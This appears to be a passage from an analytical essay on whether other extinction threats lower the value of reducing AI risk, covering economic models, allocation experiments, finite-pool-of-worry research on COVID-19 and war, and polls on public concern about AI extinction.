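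Suppose somebody cuts this century's extinction risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century and the expected future after it, which are worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century. The cut is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, namely half a century of human life.

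That is already awkward for pessimists, who tend to think that high risk makes prevention more valuable. It is worse for them if the same effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, because removing a tenth of a point is then worth a hundred times as much when the total risk is 0.2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. If later centuries are better or more populous than this one, there is more to lose, but high risk also reduces the value of prevention more sharply. On the most optimistic growth assumption in the body of the paper, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth roughly ten thousand times as much at 0.2 per cent as at 20 per cent.

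Thorstad's *r* covers every threat at once, but splitting it up shows what his model implies for someone judging AI alone. If AI poses a 10 per cent risk each century and nothing else is dangerous, removing the AI risk for this century is worth *v*, the value of one century of human life. If there are three other threats of the same size, it is worth only 0.21*v*. Removing the AI risk then raises the chance of surviving this century by 7.3 percentage points instead of 10, and survival is worth 2.9 centuries instead of 10 because the other threats continue in later centuries. Together, these effects reduce the value of removing the AI risk by nearly 80 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when only the smaller gain in the chance of survival is counted.

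Most of this discount depends on assuming that the danger never ends. If all four threats are dangerous this century and then fade, surviving the century leads to a long future with or without the other three, and the discount falls back to about 27 per cent. Two people who agree about every risk this century can therefore differ sharply on the value of removing one, because they disagree about the risks in later centuries.

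Thorstad accepts that a short "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by safety, would rescue the case for prevention. He traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan. He compares someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces that daily chance for a year. The first should spend a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time left. Similarly, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each perilous century and 0.01 per cent in each safe century that follows, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perils last for two centuries, but a tenth of one century if they last for fifty.

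Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Pessimists usually blame new technology for the danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how this would make extinction so much less likely. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk nearly vanishes. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the threats that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. These are good reasons for doubt, but Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period.

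An intervention is worth more if it lasts. In Thorstad's simple model with a 20 per cent risk, cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every future century is worth 45 centuries of human life. Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in avoiding it, but they make a related exception for interventions that people believe will work. People can approve such an intervention and lower their estimate of the risk, which makes them more patient again. Someone who expects several catastrophes might therefore be more willing to pay for a lasting international body that could handle all of them than for a project that makes AI safer for ten years.

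### What people would pay to avoid dying

Economists have studied the same problem for individual deaths. A soldier with a bad heart has less reason to pay for a bulletproof vest, because his heart may kill him anyway. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, an undated working paper by DeShazo and Cameron, calls this the "why bother" effect. But the soldier also has less reason to hold on to his money, since he may not live to spend it. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) calls this the "dead-anyway" effect. Because of this second effect, a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

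The standard formula shows how the dead-anyway effect works. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) gives the rate at which a person trades money for a small cut in the chance of dying as (*u*ₐ − *u*d) / ((1 − *p*)*u*ₐ′ + *p* *u*d′). The numerator is how much better it is to be alive than dead. The denominator is the average value of an extra pound to someone with a chance *p* of dying, where the pound is worth *u*ₐ′ to the living and *u*d′ to the dead. A pound is normally worth less to the dead, so as *p* rises the denominator shrinks and the person will pay more for the same cut in risk.

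Suppose a woman has £100,000, no heirs, and a 10 per cent chance of dying from a disease this year. Assume also that every pound is worth the same to her while she lives and nothing once she is dead. If nothing else threatens her, she will pay up to £10,000 for a cure, because being sure to live with £90,000 is as good as a 90 per cent chance of living with £100,000. If she also faces a 90 per cent chance of dying from something else, the cure raises her chance of survival by one percentage point instead of ten. She will still pay up to £10,000, because each point is now worth ten times as much of her money.

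They don't cancel out if she has children. Suppose a pound left to them is worth half as much to her as a pound she can spend herself. She will then pay £5,000 for the cure if nothing else threatens her, but only about £900 if something else has a 90 per cent chance of killing her, because the money will do some good even if she dies. More generally, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) find in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* that, under reasonable assumptions, a background risk of death lowers what people will pay for safety. The effect is negligible when the background risk is small, but can be substantial when it is large.

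Nobody can inherit money after extinction, but money spent beforehand can still do good. Spending on meals, holidays or medicine this year helps people even if everyone dies in 2060, so someone who expects several catastrophes has reason to prefer it to preventing just one of them. A railway that opens in 2070 would be useless in that case, so a government that refuses to spend on AI safety because it thinks climate change will probably end humanity should be just as reluctant to build the railway.

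Insurance can weaken the dead-anyway effect for individuals. Breyer and Felder's *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there is no market in annuities and life insurance. An annuity lets people give up money they would have left behind in exchange for more while they live. Nobody can make such a bargain about extinction, because no one would be left to collect.

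DeShazo and Cameron found that people wanted prevention of an illness less when they thought themselves at high risk from other illnesses. The study asked a nationally representative sample of more than 1,600 people to choose between programmes that would reduce their risk of various major illnesses at a stated cost, or to choose neither. It also found that having had an illness before could more than triple a person's demand for preventing its return.

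This is evidence of discounting in ordinary people, though for risks to their own health rather than extinction. It doesn't show which kind of discounting they do. Someone who expects a heart attack may turn down a cancer programme because she thinks she will die anyway, or because she would rather spend the money on her heart. DeShazo and Cameron favour the second explanation, that people move their money towards the risks they think are greatest. Respondents also brought their own beliefs about their health to the survey, so those who feared other illnesses may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

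### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Background risk instead raises the value of averting one catastrophe if the others would leave people alive but poorer. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two disasters that are certain to strike at a known date unless averted, each of which would halve consumption. If only one were coming, society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption, today and at that date, to avert it. If the second were coming too, society would give up 40 per cent to avert the first alone.

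Expecting a second disaster can make it worth more to prevent the first, because the second would make people poorer, and losing half of a small income hurts more than losing half of a large one if people are as averse to risk as economists usually assume. So a woman who expects climate change to wreck the economy has a reason to pay more to prevent a pandemic that would do further damage, but a reason to pay less if she expects climate change to kill everyone. If a poll only asks whether climate change is a serious threat, her answer would be the same in both cases.

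Martin and Pindyck also show why society might sensibly leave one of these disasters alone. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption. Society would pay up to 40 per cent to avert either one, so each is worth averting on its own. But once society has paid to avert the first, it is poorer and would give up at most 33 per cent of what remains to avert the second, so it does best by averting just one.

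With three disasters, the best one to avert alone may not be part of the best overall plan. In one of the paper's examples, society would pay up to half its consumption to avert the first disaster and up to three-eighths to avert either of the others. Averting the first costs a third of consumption, and averting each of the others costs a fifth. If society can avert only one, it should choose the first, but if it can avert any number, it should avert the other two and accept the risk of the first.

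This is a respectable argument for giving a serious threat low priority, even without assuming the threat is unlikely. But it applies only when prevention would take a large share of world income, because single projects are huge or there are very many of them. Under one common assumption about risk aversion, if averting each of many small disasters costs 1.5 per cent of consumption and is worth 2 per cent, society should avert about 17 and then stop. Someone who says the world can't afford to deal with both AI and climate change would have to show that the combined cost is on this scale. The argument also applies only if there are survivors to bear the cost, so it doesn't hold for extinctions, where averting one makes it more valuable to avert the next.

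### How people divide money between extinction risks

Working this out is hard, so people are unlikely to do it well by instinct. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to play the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants learned how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Spending half the budget would achieve half the reduction. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

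The best strategy depends on two numbers for each disaster. One is *s*, the chance of surviving it if nobody spends anything. The other is *a*, its "addressability", which is how much *s* would rise if the whole budget were spent on that disaster. A small amount of money raises humanity's overall chance of survival in proportion to *a*/*s*, so the first dollar should go to the disaster with the lowest *s*/*a*, a ratio that Elga and colleagues call "complacency". Spending raises the chance of surviving that disaster, and therefore its ratio. Once the ratio reaches that of the next disaster, the director should fund both and keep their ratios equal.

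If *k* disasters receive money, each should get 1/*k* of the budget, plus the average starting ratio of those *k* disasters, minus its own starting ratio.

| Disaster | Chance it happens (%) | Reduction if it gets the whole budget (points) | *s*/*a* | Best allocation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 18 | 0 |

Humanity's chance of survival is 9 per cent if the director spends nothing, 19 per cent if each disaster gets a third of the money, and 27 per cent with the best allocation. Spending is equally effective against A and B, but the best allocation gives A seven times as much as B purely because A is deadlier. An extra 40 percentage points would triple the chance of surviving A, from 20 to 60 per cent, but would less than double the chance of surviving B.

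Most people probably find it odd that a 40-point reduction in risk is worth more when it applies to the deadliest threat. With ordinary disasters, such as three floods in different towns, the damage prevented adds up, so a 40-point reduction would count the same wherever it came from. With extinction, the chances of surviving each threat multiply, so it is a mistake to neglect the deadliest one just because humanity probably won't survive it anyway. Elga and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4 to 9 per cent is better than raising the chance of surviving another from 40 to 80 per cent.

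In the first experiment, in November 2023, 783 participants each solved six of 120 problems. The researchers had designed the problems so that the best answers ranged from splitting the money evenly to spending it all on one disaster. Participants spread the money too evenly. Their allocations had an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They gave more to disasters where money helped more, but did not give enough to the ones humanity was least likely to survive.

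The researchers then fitted a simple rule in which a disaster gets more money if it is easy to address and less if humanity is likely to survive it, with a separate weight for each factor. The best allocations called for a weight of 3.63 on the chance of survival and 2.98 on addressability, while participants' choices implied 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore came fairly close to the best weight on addressability but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Simply misreading the task as one of adding up survival chances wouldn't explain this, because participants should then have put all their money on the most addressable disaster, and they didn't.

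Perhaps the wording was to blame. In January 2024, Elga and his colleagues gave the same 120 problems to new participants in two versions. One version (797 people) described how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. The other (492 people) also stated the number by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster. That number would be 3 for disaster A above and 1.8 for B, which nearly tells people to start with A.

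Neither new version improved people's allocations, and if anything both made them worse. The correlation between people's allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both versions, and the implied weight on the chance of survival fell to 0.34 in one and 0.40 in the other. The average allocations closely followed those of the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The researchers also report that average allocations did not differ between versions, but they could not have differed, because three shares of one budget always average a third. A regression that allowed for this also found no significant effect of the wording.

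The researchers recruited 3,603 people and kept the 2,072 who finished and passed a trial designed to catch inattention or misunderstanding, so these participants were the more careful ones. In the version with multipliers, 59 per cent failed that trial, compared with about a third in the other versions, so the multipliers seem to have confused people more than they helped.

The experiments test only one form of discounting, priority. Participants were given the probabilities, so they could not judge a disaster less likely because of the others. They also had to spend all the money on the three disasters, so they could not decide that preventing extinction wasn't worth it. The even spreading suggests that people who face several threats do not concentrate on one and forget the rest. A minor threat may even get more than it should. The deadliest threat is underfunded, so a person who considers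 AI the greatest danger could still give it too little.

It is not clear why participants underfunded the deadliest disasters. Some may have thought a disaster with a 4 per cent chance of survival was hopeless. Others may have paid attention mainly to the reductions in risk, which charities usually advertise. The disasters were also abstract, and people might choose differently between nuclear war and AI, about which they already have opinions. Elga and colleagues add that in reality the first million dollars usually achieves more than the last, which would be a reason to spread money more evenly than their rule recommends. They also want the study repeated with policymakers.

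An experimenter could directly test whether people discount the value of reducing one risk when others remain. Participants would receive money to spend on preventing one disaster, keep, or give to a hospital, while the experimenter varied only the danger from other disasters. If people followed the arithmetic, they would spend less on preventing the disaster as the other risks grew, but a third risk would not lead them to favour one extinction risk over another.

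### Removing one bullet of several

People may also undervalue removing one risk because others remain. Psychologists use the term "zero-risk bias" for the preference for eliminating a risk completely, even over a larger reduction that leaves some of it. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example of the related "certainty effect", people value cutting a chance of death from 10 per cent to zero more than cutting it from 30 to 20 per cent, although both save the same number of lives.

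In the classic example of Russian roulette, most people value going from four bullets to three in a six-chamber gun less than going from one bullet to none. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more for the first change, because of the dead-anyway effect. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from a third to a half, while removing the only bullet raises it from five-sixths to one.

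Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. If it is the only threat, removing it cuts the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to zero. If there are three other independent threats of the same size, removing AI cuts the total risk from 34.4 per cent to 27.1 per cent, which doesn't feel like safety. The second reduction is still worth 73 per cent as much as the first in terms of survival. Someone with a strong preference for certainty might value it at far less, which the difference in survival odds wouldn't justify.

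How much people value removing one risk may depend on how they think about the threats. If AI accounts for a fifth of the extinction risk, a campaigner can truthfully describe the same project as eliminating the danger from AI or as reducing the danger of extinction by a fifth, but the first sounds more complete. Pratt and Zeckhauser's examples concern one person's death, so it is a guess that people react to extinction in the same way.

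Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans for dividing the money, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk of extinction. This should make the best plan easier to choose, since nobody would have to multiply anything. But a plan that eliminated one threat would then look like a partial reduction, just like the others. If people undervalue partial reductions, some might decide that no plan is worth paying for.

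## Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

People who become more worried about one threat usually pay less attention to others, but they seldom become much less worried about them. Most of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers checked whether the disease had made people less concerned about climate change. Two British polls from early 2022 suggest the same pattern for threats of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many more people chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, but the share who chose climate change stayed almost the same.

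Discounting a threat because one has no worry left for it would be cruder than calculating how much preventing it would achieve. Someone who reasons that safe AI is worth less if a nuclear war is coming has at least thought about AI, unlike someone too frightened of the war to think about anything else.

### Two opposite predictions

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber traces the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, to a 1991 finding by Linville and Fischer. She warns that a campaign that made global warming more frightening might leave people less concerned about other dangers. Her real-world example is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when growing fear of terrorism seems to have reduced concern about the environment and civil liberties.

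The rival idea, affect generalisation, is that worry about one threat increases worry about others. It goes back to experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983. People who had read a short news report of a tragic event gave higher estimates of how common many other dangers were, even dangers unrelated to the report.

Suppose a man rates his worry about nuclear war at 6 out of 10 and his worry about AI at 5. Then two nuclear powers come close to war, and his rating for nuclear war jumps to 9. If his capacity for worry is limited, his rating for AI should fall, but if worry about one threat spreads to others, it should rise. If it stays at 5, the result is harder to interpret, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

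He might also set AI aside deliberately. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this "rational prioritization". People in acute danger compare the risks they face and temporarily give the slower ones lower priority. This can happen even if people's capacity for emotion is unlimited, and the man may still think AI is as dangerous as before.

Before the pandemic, there was little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber reports an experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2004) in which Argentine farmers planned their crops under two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather. The farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation was the same in both scenarios. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics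 tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

But *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) points out that only 14 farmers took part. With so few people, even a correlation of −0.50 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Also, the political worry was partly about taxes, and a farmer who has just heard that his harvest may fail has good reason to worry less about the tax on it.

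Opinion polls also offered some support. The share of Americans who thought climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis. Ekinci and Van Lange note that politicians had also changed what they told voters about the climate, which may explain the fall just as well.

### Climate change during the pandemic

The pandemic allowed a much better test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,858 UK residents who were questioned in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family",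 the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it.

In the second survey, 55 per cent said climate change was a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33 per cent said the opposite. For the future of the UK, the two were almost level, at 42 and 43 per cent.

On Twitter, by contrast, the word "climate" became much less common. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets from the UK, and the share containing the word fell from 0.145 per cent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. The lowest monthly share before the pandemic, 0.104 per cent, was still above the highest afterwards, 0.085 per cent, so a few unusually busy months beforehand don't explain the drop.

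Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the 2008 recession. This would reconcile the hypothesis with the evidence, but the hypothesis would then predict little unless somebody could say in advance which worries are permanent.

Other events may also have hidden a fall in concern. The fourteen months between the surveys included school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, but people who had heard about these events did not change their views of climate change any differently from people who hadn't. A more serious limitation is that the questions were about how serious people thought climate change was, and someone can think it is as serious as ever but feel less worried about it.

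Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested whether worry about one threat reduces worry about others, and whether attention to one threat reduces attention to others (the "finite pool of attention" hypothesis). In the United States, Italy and China, as people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

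*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a poster with early results, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Most of the survey responses came from six cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York) between December 2019 and August 2020.

The effects in the surveys were tiny, however. In the supplement to the preprint *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, worry about climate change rose very slightly as daily COVID-19 cases increased, while the amount people thought about it fell very slightly. Worry about the economy rose several times as fast, as would be expected during a lockdown.

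The link between worries was much stronger when Sisco and colleagues compared individuals. Among 5,059 Americans in April 2020, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change, after controlling for party, ideology, age, income and education.

Worry does not simply spread from COVID-19 to everything else. People who feared the virus were not more worried about illegal immigration, and the link with worry about the economy was only a third as strong as the link with worry about climate change. Something more specific probably connects worry about the virus and the climate, such as trust in the scientists who warn about both. Still, the results count against a finite pool of worry, which predicts that the people most afraid of COVID-19 would worry least about the climate.

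### Attention is not worry

Attention is limited because time spent reading about COVID-19 can't also be spent reading about climate change. Worry, as surveys measure it, doesn't take up time in this way. A woman whose father is in hospital with COVID-19 may go a month without thinking about climate change, then truthfully tell a pollster that she is as worried about it as she was last year.

This distinction explains most of the apparent conflict between the pandemic studies. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh read their results as support for the finite pool of worry. According to *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), their university's summary, the number of tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. There were fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases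 and deaths were higher, even after the researchers controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. But tweet counts measure attention, so Sisco and colleagues would expect this result.

Facebook users' attention to climate change fell even more sharply. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link Americans shared on the site and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80 per cent in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

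The emotions in the tweets are harder to reconcile with steady worry. Smirnov and Hsieh found that as COVID-19 cases rose, climate tweets contained less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three standard tools that score the emotion in a text. Tweets again expressed less fear and anxiety about the climate when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

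The climate tweets could have become calmer at the height of the pandemic because people worried less about the climate, or because fearful people tweeted about the virus instead. Suppose 100 people tweet about climate change, half of them fearfully, and 30 of the fearful ones switch to tweeting about the virus. The fearful share of climate tweeters drops from 50 to 29 per cent, although nobody has become less worried about the climate. Surveys are better evidence about worry because they ask people about the subject whether or not they feel like talking about it.

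Survey results are also mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites earlier research in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. Small changes in both directions make a large general effect unlikely.

Ekinci and Van Lange tested the two hypotheses against each other in an experiment. In May 2021 they randomly assigned 402 British adults to read either a gloomy text about COVID-19 or a history of doors. The first group then wrote about what worried them most in the pandemic, and the second about what they would look for when buying a door. The COVID-19 text raised anxiety as intended. Its readers rated their anxiety at 47 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for the other group.

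Everyone then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The two groups' average donations differed by 5 pence, and the results rule out a difference of much more than 60 pence either way. A second experiment, with 400 people and a charity for refugees, also found no significant difference. Across both groups, people who felt more anxious gave slightly more in the first experiment, but not in the second.

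These experiments test whether fear of one crisis makes people less willing to pay to reduce another, so they come closer to testing discounting than most of the pandemic research does. Their main weakness is that everybody in Britain was already living with COVID-19. The people who read about doors were worried about the virus too, and after a year of lockdowns a text may have added little to that worry. In both experiments, people who felt personally closer to the pandemic gave more, which hints at affect generalisation, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

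### When war breaks out

The war in Ukraine is a more severe test than a text about a virus. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years. Just over half answered 10 for the war, and their odds of being highly concerned about such weather were 2.35 times those of people who answered 5 or less, after adjustment for age, sex and region.

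Of those who rated the war's impact at 10, 56 per cent were highly concerned, compared with 40 per cent of those who rated it 6 to 9 and 44 per cent of those least affected, so worry did not rise steadily with the impact of the war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek think that extreme experiences make people more aware of other dangers. A more ordinary explanation is that people who pick the highest number on one scale may be inclined to pick the highest on the next. Another is that a family whose roof has been shelled has more to fear from a storm.

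Other research on war has produced mixed results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less after reading a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after reading one about the climate alone. This could be discounting, or a message about two subjects may be less persuasive on either. Another experiment, in Germany, found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

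The best evidence on extinction threats comes from Britain. In January 2022 YouGov asked British adults for the most likely causes of human extinction and let them choose several. Nuclear war came first with 43 per cent, followed by climate change with 42 and a pandemic with 30. When YouGov repeated the question in March, after Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, 61 per cent chose nuclear war. Climate change was at 41 per cent, and the other causes were effectively unchanged.

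People who had become afraid of nuclear war seem mostly to have added it to their earlier choices. Some may have dropped climate change while others took it up, but the totals show no general shift from one fear to another. If the poll had allowed only one choice, most of the 18 points nuclear war gained would have had to come from the other threats, and the result would have looked like proof of a finite pool of worry.

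The invasion came close to a direct experimental test of discounting. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have raised the figure for nuclear war so much in a few weeks.

However, choosing causes from a list is a crude measure. Suppose a man doubles his estimate of extinction from nuclear war, from 10 to 20 per cent. If he thinks the war would come first, he should lower his estimate of extinction from climate change by about a ninth. A drop that small would rarely make him leave climate change out of his choices. The polls are therefore evidence against a large drop in the perceived likelihood of other threats, but not against the small drop that would be reasonable.

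Fear did not spread from nuclear war to other threats either. YouGov also asked which dangers the government should be making contingency plans for. Support for planning for nuclear war rose from 79 to 87 per cent after the invasion, but support did not rise similarly for any other threat. Planning for some threats already had too much support to gain much more, but support for planning for AI had plenty of room to rise. The table shows the answers from January, with changes since 2016 where YouGov reported them.

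| Threat | Want government plans, January 2022 (%) | Change since 2016 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 84 | +11 |
| Climate change | 81 | +6 |
| Nuclear war | 79 | +3 |
| Bees dying out | 72 | – |
| Extreme seismic events | 61 | – |
| Asteroid strike | 57 | – |
| Robots or AI | 43 | +16 |

Majorities wanted plans for six of the seven threats, and the average respondent wanted plans for nearly five. After two years of COVID-19, people still wanted to prepare for other threats as well as pandemics. Support for planning against AI grew more than support for planning against pandemics, although other events in those years may also have affected these views.

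Only 16 per cent of people polled thought the disappearance of bees was a likely cause of human extinction, but 72 per cent wanted a plan for it. People can therefore think a threat is worth preparing for even if they don't consider it a likely cause of extinction. But respondents didn't have to pay for the plans they asked for, and they might have chosen fewer if each had come with a tax rise.

### Does talk of AI extinction distract people?

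Critics of the debate about AI extinction often assume that attention or worry is finite. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes and answers it. Such critics are concerned about harms including biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The Noema essay that calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely argues more broadly that people and institutions have finite attention, so making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract them from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

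*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the first charge into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from the harms AI does today. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the fear did attract money to AI, it wouldn't follow that people had stopped dealing with present harms.

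Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in both the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

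Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of AI's immediate harms, compared with the control group.

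| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, whereas they would be negative if reading about extinction distracted people from present harms. After allowing for the 69 hypotheses they tested, Hoes and Gilardi found that only the +0.18 was clearly more than chance. That effect suggests that worry spread a little from one kind of AI risk to another, but it was weaker when they repeated the test in Study 3.

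The exception, in Study 2, only just missed statistical significance. People who had read about catastrophe thought that the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems trivial next to the end of humanity. But Study 3 was larger and found no such effect, so the −0.42 result may well have been a fluke.

Participants were consistently more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. They rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but expected both to have about the same impact. The similar impact ratings are odd, since extinction would kill everyone, but they fit the earlier finding that most people don't see the loss of humanity's whole future as uniquely bad.

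Reading five headlines differs from living through months of news about the end of the world. The participants also rated each risk separately, so they didn't have to choose between risks as a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

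There was little sign in 2023, when extinction from AI became a mainstream subject, that it distracted people from AI's present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the public warnings that spring, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November gives the critics more support, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

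None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT made people more interested in everything about AI, so concern about bias might have grown even faster without competition from extinction. But attention may also spread more easily between the harms of a single technology than between unrelated threats. A journalist who starts writing about AI because of extinction may go on to write about deepfakes, but is less likely to go on to sea levels.

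The charge that worry about extinction from AI distracts from climate change is therefore more plausible than the charge that it distracts from AI's other harms, but it has been tested less. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other issues were, but in their article they analyse only the answers about AI. If a serious AI scare affected people as COVID-19 did, they would stay about as worried about climate change but talk about it much less while the scare lasted.

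## Why do many people who think AI could end humanity not treat it as a priority?

Most American voters who expect AI to end humanity leave it out of their main political concerns, which tend to be everyday problems such as prices and healthcare. Other extinction threats probably explain only a small part of this, because voters don't put those threats first either. Those threats matter more when people compare AI directly with dangers such as nuclear war, as the CAIS statement encourages.

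Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

That leaves 2 per cent who did both. Among voters who expected extinction, 2 in every 27 named AI as a top issue, or about 7 per cent. Among the other voters, 4 in every 73 did, or about 5 per cent. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made people only slightly more likely to name it.

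Rounding makes this comparison uncertain. The published figures are whole numbers, so the share of voters who both expected extinction and named AI could be anything from 1 to 3 per cent. Voters who expected extinction could therefore have been anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to name AI. Even at 3 per cent, about nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name it.

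The limit of two issues also hides some concern about AI, because a voter may choose the economy and healthcare and put AI third. Limits on answers have the same effect in polls about the causes of extinction. Still, allowing a third or fourth answer might not have raised AI's share much. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the survey behind Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), although Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* reports that it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

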